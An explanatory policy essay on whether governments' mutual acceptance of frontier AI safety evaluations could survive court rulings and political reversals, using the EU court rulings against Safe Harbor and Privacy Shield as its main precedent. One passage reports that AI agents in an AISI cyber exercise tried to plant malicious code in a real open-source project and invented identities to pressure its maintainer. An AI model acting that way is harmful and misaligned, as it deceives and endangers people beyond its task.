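# Can Mutual Recognition of AI Safety Evaluations Survive Legal and Political Shocks?

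## What it means to accept another country's AI evaluation

Mutual recognition of AI safety evaluations means that governments accept each other's tests of advanced AI models instead of running their own. The idea comes from trade in goods, where a laboratory in one country can test a radio for sale in another. Here it applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. An evaluation is a structured test, written up in a report, of what such a model can do or how well its safeguards work.

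Recognition depends on one government's trust in another's institutions, and both courts and politicians can withdraw that trust. The EU's top court struck down Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, which let companies send personal data to the United States, and governments have suspended recognition in other fields for political reasons. How an AI agreement would fare against similar challenges depends a good deal on what a government agrees to accept.

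### What an evaluation consists of

Because nobody can test whether a model "is safe", an evaluation begins with a narrower question, such as whether the model can break into a small company's network without human help. In July 2026, for example, British and American government evaluators asked a similar question about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

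The evaluators then need access to the model, and the public version is often unsuitable because developers usually add filters that block dangerous requests. A tester who leaves the filters on measures them as much as the model. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the evaluators switched off the safeguards on the closed American models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also given models open internet access during tests, because a capable human attacker would have it.

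One of the two tasks, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University containing 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The score reflects how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and never reached the worst outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The other task, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

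The last part of an evaluation is the report, which readers have to rely on when judging how much the numbers show. The Kimi K3 evaluators reported that their simulated network had no active defenders, that the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm, and that the builders had deliberately included a way in. They concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it initial access.

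AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out some rules for evaluation reports that government evaluators from several countries have agreed on. Evaluators should fix their objective before they start, describe each evaluation separately, state their uncertainty, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They left open how much to publish. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute has since argued that evaluators should publish openly but withhold hazardous test material and details of how to get past safeguards. A foreign regulator may therefore receive a report that lacks the most dangerous details.

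### Why avoid a second test

The most obvious reason to accept another country's evaluation is the cost of repeating it. In the Kimi K3 test, each attempt at the simulated network could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so ten attempts at one task could use a billion. Public evaluators also have small budgets. The American one receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

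Developers face the same work when they deal with several evaluators. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (May 2026) describes separate partnerships with the American and British evaluators. Two such partnerships are manageable, but twenty, each with its own access terms and test schedule, would be much harder. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes firms that already do not know which AI rules to follow or whom to hire to check that they comply.

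The tests can also do harm. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that, during a cyber exercise at AISI in the summer of 2026, AI agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainer into approving it. Each country that repeats such a test takes on some of that risk again, and many countries have no evaluator able to run one.

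A second test still has some value because it can catch a mistake in the first. Under mutual recognition, a mistake in one test misleads every government that relies on it. Such mistakes are likely. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites an international expert report's finding that current techniques often fail to predict how models perform in the real world.

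### Who does the testing

AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models, including unreleased ones, through voluntary arrangements with developers, and it has no power to block a release.

Its American counterpart is part of NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST, and by November 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It too works by voluntary agreement. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. The following month, a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law, as reported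 in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A foreign regulator that uses the centre's results would be relying on a body with a declared interest in how strict that regulator is.

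Unlike the other two institutions, the EU AI Office enforces the law as well as evaluating models. It is part of the European Commission and supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, with legal powers to demand documents and carry out its own evaluations.

All three work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain became its coordinator when the Network changed its name, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026 but does not approve models.

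### A worked case

Suppose a developer in country A builds a model, M. Before release, A's public evaluator tests M for cyberattack ability with its cyber filters off. It gives M ten attempts at a 32-step simulated network attack, each capped at 100 million tokens, and M completes the attack in three of them. A's authorities read the report and allow the release on condition that the developer keeps the filters on for the public.

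The developer now wants to sell M in country B. Under B's law, nobody may offer a frontier model until B's regulator concludes that the model would not give attackers serious help. The regulator has A's report. It can accept the report, or question it by asking for the transcripts or a rerun of some tasks. It can also set the report aside and test M itself, if it has the staff and the developer will provide an unfiltered version.

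The case is invented, but AISI recorded the same score, three completions in ten attempts, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones". With so few attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for M's true success rate runs from about 7% to about 65%. If B's regulator sets its threshold at 50%, it cannot tell from the report whether M is above or below it.

The M that reaches customers in B may also be more capable than the M in the report, even though both have the same name. AISI found that a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (a later saved version of the same model) solved a simulated network that no model had solved before.

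### Four things country B can recognise

At a minimum, B accepts the raw test result, that M finished three attempts in ten under the stated conditions. B trusts A's evaluator to have measured honestly and competently on this one occasion, but decides every later question itself, including whether the task matters and how much ability is too much. B still adopts some of A's judgment. AISI has shown that raising the cap on computing power changes the capability that testers measure, so the result partly reflects A's choice of a 100-million-token cap.

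B can go further and recognise the competence of the testing body. It examines A's evaluator once (its staff, methods, security, and independence from developers and ministers) and then accepts the evaluator's results within an agreed field. Product regulation does this through accreditation, in which a specialist body inspects laboratories so that nobody has to re-examine each certificate. B gives up the choice of tasks and methods in tests that nobody has yet designed, and it must notice if the evaluator gets worse.

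Recognising the decision that M passes is a larger step, because that decision depends on a threshold for acceptable risk. A's authorities judged three completions in ten, with filters on for the public, to be acceptable. A country with older hospital computers or a hostile neighbour might decide differently on the same evidence.

The threshold may even be secret. Under a US executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, both sets a classified standard for cyber capability and determines which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement. The designation triggers early government access and does not certify that a model is safe. A foreign government that adopted it would be relying on a threshold it might not be allowed to see.

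B accepts the most when it treats A's rules as equivalent to its own. It finds that A's system as a whole protects people about as well as its own, and lets in whatever A lets in. B leaves it to A to choose which risks to test for, set the thresholds, and take action when a developer cheats. B also relies on A's rules remaining adequate, though A's parliament or president can change them the next year. The European Commission's adequacy decisions on personal data, including those for Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, are findings of this kind.

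A finding of equivalence gives a court or a new government far more to attack than acceptance of a raw result does, because it requires trust in a foreign legal system for as long as the finding stands, rather than in one finished piece of work. The British and American institutes mostly produce raw results. The Kimi K3 report, for example, contains measurements and an assessment of what they imply, but no ruling on whether anyone may sell the model.

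### Binding, one-sided and informal recognition

B can accept any of these things in three legal forms. A binding agreement obliges A and B to accept them from each other. Refusal is a breach unless the agreement has a safeguard clause, which lets a party refuse or re-test a particular result without leaving the agreement. An equivalence decision is B's own finding that A's rules are good enough to rely on. It creates no obligation to A, and B can usually revoke it alone. Under informal reliance, B's regulator reads A's report and gives it some weight, but may stop doing so without telling anyone.

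As of December 2026, no published agreement binds any government to accept another's evaluation of a frontier model. Governments do cooperate, and they can choose to rely informally on each other's evaluations. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), Britain and Canada promised in October 2026 to explore "coordinated evaluation activities" and to work on standards that would "enable recognition" of good security practices. These commitments are at most preparation for accepting each other's evaluations.

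Larger groups have gone no further. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, had called in September for mandatory testing before release, common standards and possibly a new international body. The closest text to a recognition agreement is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government, which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November. They committed to a common evaluation framework and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. These commitments would make A's report easier for B to read, but they do not oblige B to accept it. The United States, home to many of the leading developers, signed neither document, and the EU as a body did not sign the second.

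### Legal and political shocks

A legal shock is a court ruling or a change in the law that removes a condition an agreement depends on. In the worked example, a consumer group in B might persuade a judge that the statute requires B's regulator to assess M itself, and that accepting A's verdict was therefore unlawful. Or A's legislature might repeal the law that kept its evaluator independent.

A political shock is a government's decision to suspend, ignore or leave an agreement, often after a change of leadership or during another dispute. It can happen without a court ruling or any decline in the quality of the tests. A small example became public in October 2026, when Washington dropped a request that American developers not share new models with AISI before release, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

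Surveillance disputes can cause legal and political shocks at the same time, and AI testing is exposed to them because intelligence services already have close ties to it. The NSA has a role in testing, and NIST says its agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, with evaluators from across government. Britain and Canada plan to pass sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

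Suppose M finds an unknown flaw in widely used software during A's test, and A's intelligence service keeps the flaw for its own use. When this becomes public, B's government might suspend cooperation within days. A company in B that had sent confidential system data to A's evaluator could also ask a court to rule that A's surveillance law makes such transfers illegal, and that case would continue even if the governments reconciled.

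## How the EU's top court struck down Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield

The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose rulings on EU law bind every member state, struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015 and its replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2020. Both rulings came in lawsuits over American surveillance, and those lawsuits grew out of a complaint by one Austrian Facebook user, Max Schrems.

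### How the schemes worked

Under the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, companies could freely send personal data abroad only if the receiving country protected it adequately. The European Commission could issue an adequacy decision finding that a country met this standard. All member states had to accept the finding, and companies could then send data to that country without asking permission.

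The United States had no general privacy law for the Commission to assess, so the two sides built a scheme around individual companies. On 21 July 2000 the US Department of Commerce published privacy principles, including what a company must tell people and how it must secure their data. Five days later the Commission decided that companies following the principles gave adequate protection.

A company could join Safe Harbor by sending the US Department of Commerce a letter, signed by a company officer, that described its privacy policy and named the body that would hear complaints. It could rely on the scheme from that day, without a regulator inspecting it first. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was mainly responsible for enforcement and could pursue a company for deception if it broke its published promises. According to the Court of Justice of the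 European Union's *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), the scheme had 3,246 members by September 2013, and a significant number of them did not fully comply.

The principles bound companies but not the US government. They also yielded to national security, public interest and law enforcement requirements, and companies had to obey US law where it conflicted with the principles.

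Privacy Shield, which the Commission adopted on 12 July 2016, kept Safe Harbor's self-certification, enforcement by US agencies and national security exception. Its most important additions were promises from the US government. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence set out the limits on US surveillance in a letter, and the Secretary of State promised a new Ombudsperson to handle Europeans' complaints about that surveillance.

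### The case against Safe Harbor

Schrems complained to Ireland's data protection regulator on 25 June 2013, soon after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the scale of the agency's surveillance. Facebook's European users had contracts with its Irish subsidiary, which sent their data to servers in the United States, and Schrems asked the regulator to stop the transfers. The regulator refused to investigate because it had no evidence that the NSA had looked at Schrems's own data, and because the Commission had already found American protection adequate.

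Schrems challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court. The judge accepted that surveillance served legitimate purposes, but found that Snowden had exposed a "significant over-reach" and that EU citizens had no effective right to be heard about it. Schrems had not formally challenged Safe Harbor, but the High Court saw that his complaint depended on whether Safe Harbor was lawful. In July 2014 the High Court asked the Court of Justice whether a national regulator was "absolutely bound" by the Commission's finding.

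The Court of Justice held that a regulator must examine such a complaint with complete independence. The regulator cannot overrule the Commission, but if it finds the complaint convincing, it must be able to go to a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice. If the regulator rejects the complaint, the complainant can go to a national court in the same way. Anyone whose data is sent from the EU to the US can therefore start a case that ends with the Court reviewing the whole agreement.

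The Court then went beyond the High Court's question and reviewed Safe Harbor itself. It began with the word "adequate", which the directive did not define. The Court held that a foreign country need not copy EU law, but its own legal order must provide protection that is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's and works in practice. The Court treated the Commission's approval of a set of company promises as a judgment on the American legal system.

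Two further points made the test hard to pass. The Commission has to keep checking that its finding is still justified, and the Court will consider events after the decision, so an agreement that was lawful when signed can become unlawful later. The Court also said its review "should be strict" because privacy is a fundamental right and the transfers affect so many people.

The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Safe Harbor without closely examining its privacy principles, because the Commission had never stated that the United States ensured adequate protection through its laws or international commitments. The Commission's decision contained nothing about legal limits on state surveillance or remedies against it, since the Federal Trade Commission dealt only with commercial disputes. The Court also annulled the scheme's safeguard clause, which let national regulators suspend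 transfers to a particular company only under strict conditions, such as an imminent risk of grave harm. The Commission had no authority to narrow the regulators' powers in this way.

The Commission's own papers counted against it. In November 2013 it had concluded that Safe Harbor in its current form "cannot be maintained" and described the scheme as a conduit for American intelligence agencies. It opened talks with Washington instead of revoking Safe Harbor, because revoking it would have hurt the companies using it. Those talks had not produced a replacement when the Court ruled almost two years later.

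### The case against Privacy Shield

After the ruling, the Irish regulator finally investigated and learned that Facebook sent much of its data under standard contractual clauses. These are Commission-approved template contracts in which the foreign recipient promises to protect data to EU standards. In December 2015, Schrems rewrote his complaint to challenge transfers made under these clauses. The regulator shared his doubts because a contract between two companies cannot bind the NSA. It took the matter to the High Court on 31 May 2016.

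The Commission adopted Privacy Shield six weeks later, when the lawsuit that would end it was already under way. Facebook helped bring Privacy Shield into the case by arguing that the Commission's new finding about the United States also bound the regulator on transfers made under the clauses. The High Court heard evidence on US law, with the US government taking part, and in May 2018 sent eleven questions to the EU's top court, including one directly about the Ombudsperson.

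For Privacy Shield, the Commission included the finding missing from its 2000 Safe Harbor decision. It described American surveillance law at length and concluded that the United States ensured adequate protection. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that conclusion in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020).

Much of the ruling concerns section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a US statute that lets the government monitor foreigners abroad to gather intelligence. Under one programme, PRISM, internet companies must hand the NSA all communications to and from a chosen "selector", such as an email address. Under another, UPSTREAM, telecoms companies let the agency copy and filter traffic passing through the internet's main cables. A special American court approves the programmes each year but does not check whether the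 agency has properly chosen the individuals it targets. Under EU law, a statute that permits such intrusion must itself set clear limits. The Court found that section 702 set none and gave foreigners no guarantees.

The other main source of authority was Executive Order 12333. The High Court had found that it allowed the NSA to tap undersea cables and collect data before it reached American soil, without a governing statute or judicial oversight. President Obama's 2014 directive, PPD-28, extended some protection to foreigners but still allowed bulk collection. The US government conceded, in reply to a question from the Court, that the directive gave people no rights they could enforce against US authorities in court.

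The Court then considered whether Privacy Shield's Ombudsperson could make up for the lack of an effective remedy in US courts. It assessed the office against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which entitles people to an effective remedy before an independent and impartial tribunal. The Secretary of State appointed the Ombudsperson, a State Department official who reported to the Secretary. The agreement did not protect the Ombudsperson from dismissal or give the office power to issue binding orders to the intelligence services. The US government had promised that the services would correct any violation the Ombudsperson found, but Europeans could not go to court to enforce that promise.

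The High Court had asked the Court of Justice to settle whether American law should be compared with the Charter or with what European governments themselves do in the name of national security, and the Court of Justice chose the Charter. That choice has a political drawback. Because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, the Court can hold a foreign government to a standard that EU law does not fully impose on European intelligence services.

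### Faults in the text and faults in American law

Better drafting could have fixed some of the defects the Court found, but others lay in American law, which neither the Commission nor the Department of Commerce could change.

| Fault | Scheme | Where it lay | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding that the United States ensured adequate protection | Safe Harbor | Text of the decision | The Commission, if the finding was true |
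| Limits on national regulators' power to suspend transfers | Safe Harbor | Text of the decision | The Commission |
| Ombudsperson without independence or binding powers | Privacy Shield | Terms offered by the US government | The US government, at least in part |
| Bulk collection without judicial review | Privacy Shield | Presidential orders | The president or Congress |
| No limits on the surveillance of foreigners in section 702 | Privacy Shield | US statute | Congress |

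The omission in the first row was more than a drafting error. By 2013 the Commission believed that American agencies were using transferred data beyond what national security required and that Europeans had no legal remedy, so it could not honestly have added the missing sentence to Safe Harbor. When it included such a sentence in Privacy Shield, the Court compared it with American law and rejected it.

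Both schemes contained a national security exception. Even if the negotiators had deleted it, American companies would still have had to obey American surveillance orders. Privacy Shield's Ombudsperson was meant to make up for weaknesses in US law without changing it.

### What happened after each ruling

An adequacy decision binds every national regulator until the Court strikes it down, so companies had years of warning from the litigation but no transition period after the ruling. Ten days after the Safe Harbor ruling, the EU's data protection regulators, meeting as the Article 29 Working Party (2015), declared that any transfer still relying on the scheme was unlawful. They said companies could keep using standard contractual clauses for the time being, along with binding corporate rules for transfers within a multinational group. If the EU and the US found no solution by the end of January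 2016, the regulators said, they might begin coordinated enforcement.

During this interval, the regulators held back from joint enforcement, but they did not make the transfers lawful, and each could still act on a complaint. *Digital Trade, Data Protection and the EU Adequacy Club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2025) describes the interval as a four-month grace period, which overstates what the regulators offered.

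The regulators were blunter in 2020. A week after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board, the successor to the Working Party, told companies in its *Frequently Asked Questions on the judgment of the Court of Justice* (2020) that there was no grace period. The Court had considered keeping Privacy Shield in force temporarily to avoid a legal vacuum, but decided that no vacuum would arise, because EU law allows some transfers without an adequacy decision, for example where a person has consented. The Board added that these exceptions must not become the rule. A transfer needed to fulfil a contract, for instance, had to be occasional. The exceptions were therefore of little use to a company that sent data across the Atlantic every day.

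According to Hunton's *Department of Commerce Publishes FAQs Regarding Impact of Schrems II Decision*, the US Department of Commerce went on processing applications to join Privacy Shield and told members that they still had to keep their promises, even though they had lost the scheme's main benefit.

### Standard contractual clauses as a fallback

Most companies that wanted to continue transferring data had to use the contractual clauses, which the Court had upheld in the same judgment. Its reasons for treating them differently are useful to anyone designing a fallback. An adequacy decision is a finding about a particular country, and it is invalid if that finding is wrong. The Commission's decision approving the clauses provides a contract without making a finding about any country, and leaves companies to check before each transfer whether the law in the recipient's country allows the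 recipient to honour it.

The contract also requires a recipient that cannot comply to warn the sender, who must then suspend the transfer or end the contract. If the sender does neither, the regulator must intervene. The Court upheld the clauses because it considered these duties an effective way to stop unlawful transfers.

This fallback was weak because it depended on the same American law. Section 702 applies to data that an American communications provider holds, whatever legal mechanism was used to transfer it. The EDPB therefore told companies to assess each transfer and add protections where American law would undermine the contract, but it could not yet say what those protections might be. A company that found none sufficient had to stop the transfer or tell its regulator that it meant to continue.

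Facebook's parent company, Meta, faced that uncertainty for years. In May 2023, almost ten years after Schrems's original complaint, the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for continuing to send Europeans' data to the United States under the clauses after the Privacy Shield ruling. It also gave Meta five months to suspend the transfers. In July, before that deadline, the Commission adopted a third arrangement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which gave Meta a new legal basis for the transfers.

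### What the rulings cost

Each ruling affected thousands of companies. Safe Harbor had over 4,500 members and Privacy Shield over 5,300, according to Ferracane and colleagues. ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours free data flows, reports in *The Role and Value of Standard Contractual Clauses in EU-U.S. Digital Trade* (2020) that most Privacy Shield members were small or medium-sized.

Small firms probably suffered most from the switch to contracts. A company using the clauses may need to hire specialists to map where its data goes, pay for outside audits, and draft new clauses whenever it changes how it handles the data. Much of that expense is the same regardless of the company's size.

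Nobody seems to have measured the total. The closest estimate is by Ferracane and colleagues, who studied how adequacy decisions affect digital trade. They applied a gravity model, the standard statistical tool for explaining how much pairs of countries trade, to OECD data for 1995 to 2020. The model compares trade between the same two countries with and without an adequacy decision, controlling for anything that changed a country's trade with all its partners in a given year and for each pair's existing trade trend.

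While Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield was in force, digital trade between the EU and the United States was about 7% higher than the model would otherwise predict, or about 10% higher on a broader definition of digital trade. Adequacy decisions for other countries had no clear effect on their trade with the EU in these estimates. *Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club*, the version published in 2026, reports that adequacy decisions as a whole raised digital trade by 7–9% compared with other trade.

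These figures describe the value of an agreement while it was in force. The study provides little evidence of how much harm losing one caused. Its data are annual, and it counts 2015 as the year without an agreement, although Safe Harbor was in force for the first nine months of that year and most of the first gap fell in 2016. The data also end in 2020, so they miss nearly all of the second, longer gap. Companies that switched to contracts presumably kept much of their trade. In written evidence to the UK Parliament, a researcher who had conducted more than eighty interviews on data flows said it was hard to prove how damaging an interruption would be because empirical research was lacking.

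### How long the gaps lasted

The EU adopted Privacy Shield on 12 July 2016, 280 days after the Court struck down Safe Harbor on 6 October 2015. Replacing Privacy Shield took almost four times as long, with 1,089 days between the ruling against it on 16 July 2020 and the adoption of its successor on 10 July 2023. One likely reason is that talks on replacing Safe Harbor were already under way when the Court ruled. The 2020 judgment also required more of the United States, which now had to change how it limited surveillance and what remedies it offered.

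Gaps of this length would be a serious problem for AI evaluation because developers replace their models quickly. In 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, Opus 4.1 on 5 August and Opus 4.5 on 24 November, an average of 93 days apart. At that pace, a developer would release three models during a 280-day gap and almost twelve during a 1,089-day gap. If Opus 4.1 is excluded as a modest update, the interval is 186 days, and the longer gap would still span nearly six releases.

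In the worked example, country B's regulator could lose the right to rely on A's report about model M and not regain it until M was several generations out of date. European companies could keep sending the same kind of data under a different contract, but B's regulator would need another lawful way to judge each new model released in the meantime.

### How far two judgments can be generalised

Ferracane and colleagues count 14 adequacy decisions that the Commission adopted between 2000 and 2020. The Court has struck down two of them, both for the United States. The two rulings are closer to one long dispute than to two independent tests, because both began with the same complaint about the same company, made to the same regulator, and the 2020 judgment relies heavily on the one from 2015. So neither the overall failure rate of one in seven nor the US rate of two out of two means much.

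The survival of the other 12 decisions is also weak evidence that they are sound, because the Court rules only on cases that somebody brings. *EU adequacy assessments* (2025), a review in the Common Market Law Review, concludes that the Commission's criteria have become more robust, but that the Commission still applies them inconsistently and the tensions over mass surveillance remain unresolved. Some of the 12 might fail if a complainant as persistent as Schrems challenged them.

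The judgments establish how the EU's top court treats a finding that another country's law is good enough. The Court will compare the finding with the foreign law itself, will not accept a government's assurances in place of enforceable rights, and will not uphold the finding just because the arrangement is economically valuable. It has also applied this approach beyond the United States. In 2017 it blocked a draft agreement with Canada on airline passenger data because parts of the agreement were incompatible with the same Charter rights.

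The Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield rulings are a much weaker guide to agreements that do not affect a fundamental right. The Court applied strict review to both schemes because they exposed the private data of millions of people to a foreign state. It gave no reason to think it would review the recognition of a laboratory's radio tests, for example, in the same way. Its scrutiny of AI evaluations would depend partly on whether personal data is transferred during testing.

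## The third EU–US data agreement and the challenges to it

The European Commission adopted the EU–US Data Privacy Framework on 10 July 2023. Its negotiators had tried to fix the faults the Court of Justice found in Privacy Shield, and the framework has so far survived the only lawsuit against it to reach judgment. A US Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 on when a president may dismiss officials is a more serious threat, although the case did not concern European data.

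### What the redesign added

Little changed for companies, which still certify their own compliance with a set of privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) still enforces their promises. The negotiators concentrated on surveillance, and the new safeguards are in Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed on 7 October 2022, and in a Justice Department regulation that the attorney general issued to accompany it.

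The order sets basic requirements for all signals intelligence (the interception of communications). According to a case summary from the Court of Justice of the European Union, it allows agencies to collect data in bulk only for a specific, approved intelligence priority that they could not reasonably pursue by targeting individuals. The order does not require a judge to approve bulk collection in advance.

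The order and the regulation also replaced Privacy Shield's Ombudsperson with a Data Protection Review Court. A European's complaint about surveillance goes first to the Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who works for the Director of National Intelligence. The Review Court can then examine the classified material and change the officer's decision, and its rulings are binding. The attorney general chooses its judges from outside the government for fixed terms, may not supervise their daily work, and can dismiss them only for cause, such as misconduct or incapacity. The Ombudsperson could not issue binding decisions and had no protection from dismissal.

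Despite its name, the Review Court is part of the Justice Department, not the American judiciary. Christakis, Propp and Swire (2026) explain why in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*. To sue in an ordinary federal court, a person must show a concrete injury, which many Europeans with a privacy complaint could not do. If Congress had created a special court, opponents would almost certainly have sued over the constitutional status of its judges. The Biden administration avoided both problems by writing rules that bound the executive branch.

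Such rules have legal force while they last. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a Justice Department regulation giving authority to the Watergate special prosecutor bound the executive until it was repealed. Christakis and colleagues add that the government could repeal the Review Court's regulation only through the same public, reasoned procedure required to adopt one. The executive order is easier to undo, because a president can revoke it by signing another.

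### Latombe's challenge

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court in 2023 to annul the Commission's decision. The General Court sits below the Court of Justice and hears such actions first. Latombe also serves on the board of the French data protection regulator, but he sued as a private citizen who uses online services that send his data to the United States.

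He argued that the Review Court was not the independent tribunal established by law that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires. He also argued that American agencies could not lawfully collect Europeans' data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

The General Court rejected the whole case on 3 September 2025. On the judges' independence, it relied mainly on the rules that protect them. The attorney general must follow set criteria in appointing judges and needs a valid reason to dismiss them, and neither the attorney general nor the intelligence agencies may improperly influence their work. Latombe had objected that the attorney general consults the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a body within the executive branch, before choosing judges. The General Court replied that the board was nonetheless an independent agency.

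The General Court also accepted that Congress had not created the Review Court, but held that the content of the founding rules mattered more than their form. An executive order and a regulation could therefore offer protection "essentially equivalent" to that of a European statute if they gave the judges enough independence from the executive.

The General Court read the Privacy Shield judgment as requiring at least that a court could review bulk collection afterwards, and found that the Review Court met this requirement. It also drew on a 2021 judgment about British mass surveillance, in which the European Court of Human Rights held that safeguards become more important as an agency moves from intercepting data to using it. Because Latombe's complaint concerned only the initial interception, the General Court accepted looser controls.

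Both halves of the judgment therefore depend on the Review Court, which gives individuals a remedy and acts as the judicial check on bulk collection. If a president abolished the court, the Commission would lose its answer to both of Latombe's main complaints.

### Why the facts of 2023 decided the case

The General Court confirmed only that the United States gave adequate protection on the day the Commission adopted its decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, *Protection des données*, 2025). It left later changes in American law to the Commission, which must keep monitoring that law and can suspend, amend, narrow or repeal its decision.

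In early 2025, months before the judgment, the Trump administration fired three Democratic members of the Oversight Board, according to the law firm NGE (2026). Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, writes that the loss of members prevented the board from functioning. The board is supposed to review the work of the intelligence agencies, as well as advise on the Review Court's judges. The General Court still counted it among the safeguards.

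Allioui criticises the choice of date because the Court of Justice has previously taken later events into account. The type of lawsuit probably explains much of the difference. Schrems's cases reached the Court of Justice through a national court that asked whether the Commission's decision was still valid. Latombe asked the EU courts directly to annul the decision, and in such actions EU judges normally assess whether a measure was lawful when the institution adopted it.

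Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025, in case C-703/25 P. Ireland and the United States are parties to the appeal alongside the Commission. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), he has four grounds:

- The General Court misjudged the rules for appointing and dismissing the Review Court's judges.
- It was wrong to look only at the content of the rules that created the Review Court, and should also have considered whether they counted as law.
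- It should have required prior approval for bulk collection.
- It contradicted itself in accepting the president's power to update the list of permitted purposes for bulk collection, which Latombe says the president can do in secret.

The last point is also relevant to the Commission's duty to monitor American law, because the Commission can hardly assess a change it does not know about.

The Court of Justice had not ruled on the appeal by 19 November 2026. An appeal can concern only points of law, so the ruling may well not consider anything that has happened in Washington since 2023. The Commission could win the appeal and still lose a later case about the framework as it now operates. noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers*, the first reaction to the judgment under appeal from the privacy group Schrems chairs, called Latombe's case "a rather narrow challenge" and argued that a broader review of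 US law should reach a different result.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of misconduct. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the reason given in the removal notice was that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued over her removal. The 1914 statute creating the agency allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

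The Supreme Court decided against her on 29 June 2026 and overruled the 1935 precedent. It held that the heads of an agency like the FTC exercise executive power on the president's behalf, so Congress may not stop the president from dismissing them at will.

Under the Data Privacy Framework, the FTC has the role that an independent regulator has in Europe. Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) explains why the FTC's independence matters in EU law. The EU treaties require independent supervision of data protection, and the General Data Protection Regulation requires the European Commission to consider whether a foreign country has an independent supervisor before finding its protection adequate. In a 2010 case against Germany, the Court of Justice held that regulators must be free from government influence even when they supervise only private companies.

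noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) counts 259 places where the Commission's 2023 decision relies on the FTC. The legal problem would be much the same if there were only one, because the Commission named no other body as the main enforcer.

The FTC is one of three American bodies whose independence the Commission relied on, and the legal position of each is different.

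| Body | Role in the framework | Members' protection from dismissal | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Enforces companies' privacy promises | A 1914 statute, until the Supreme Court struck the protection down | The president can dismiss commissioners at will |
| Data Protection Review Court | Rules on complaints about surveillance | Executive order and Justice Department regulation | Protection still in force; Latombe's appeal pending in November 2026 |
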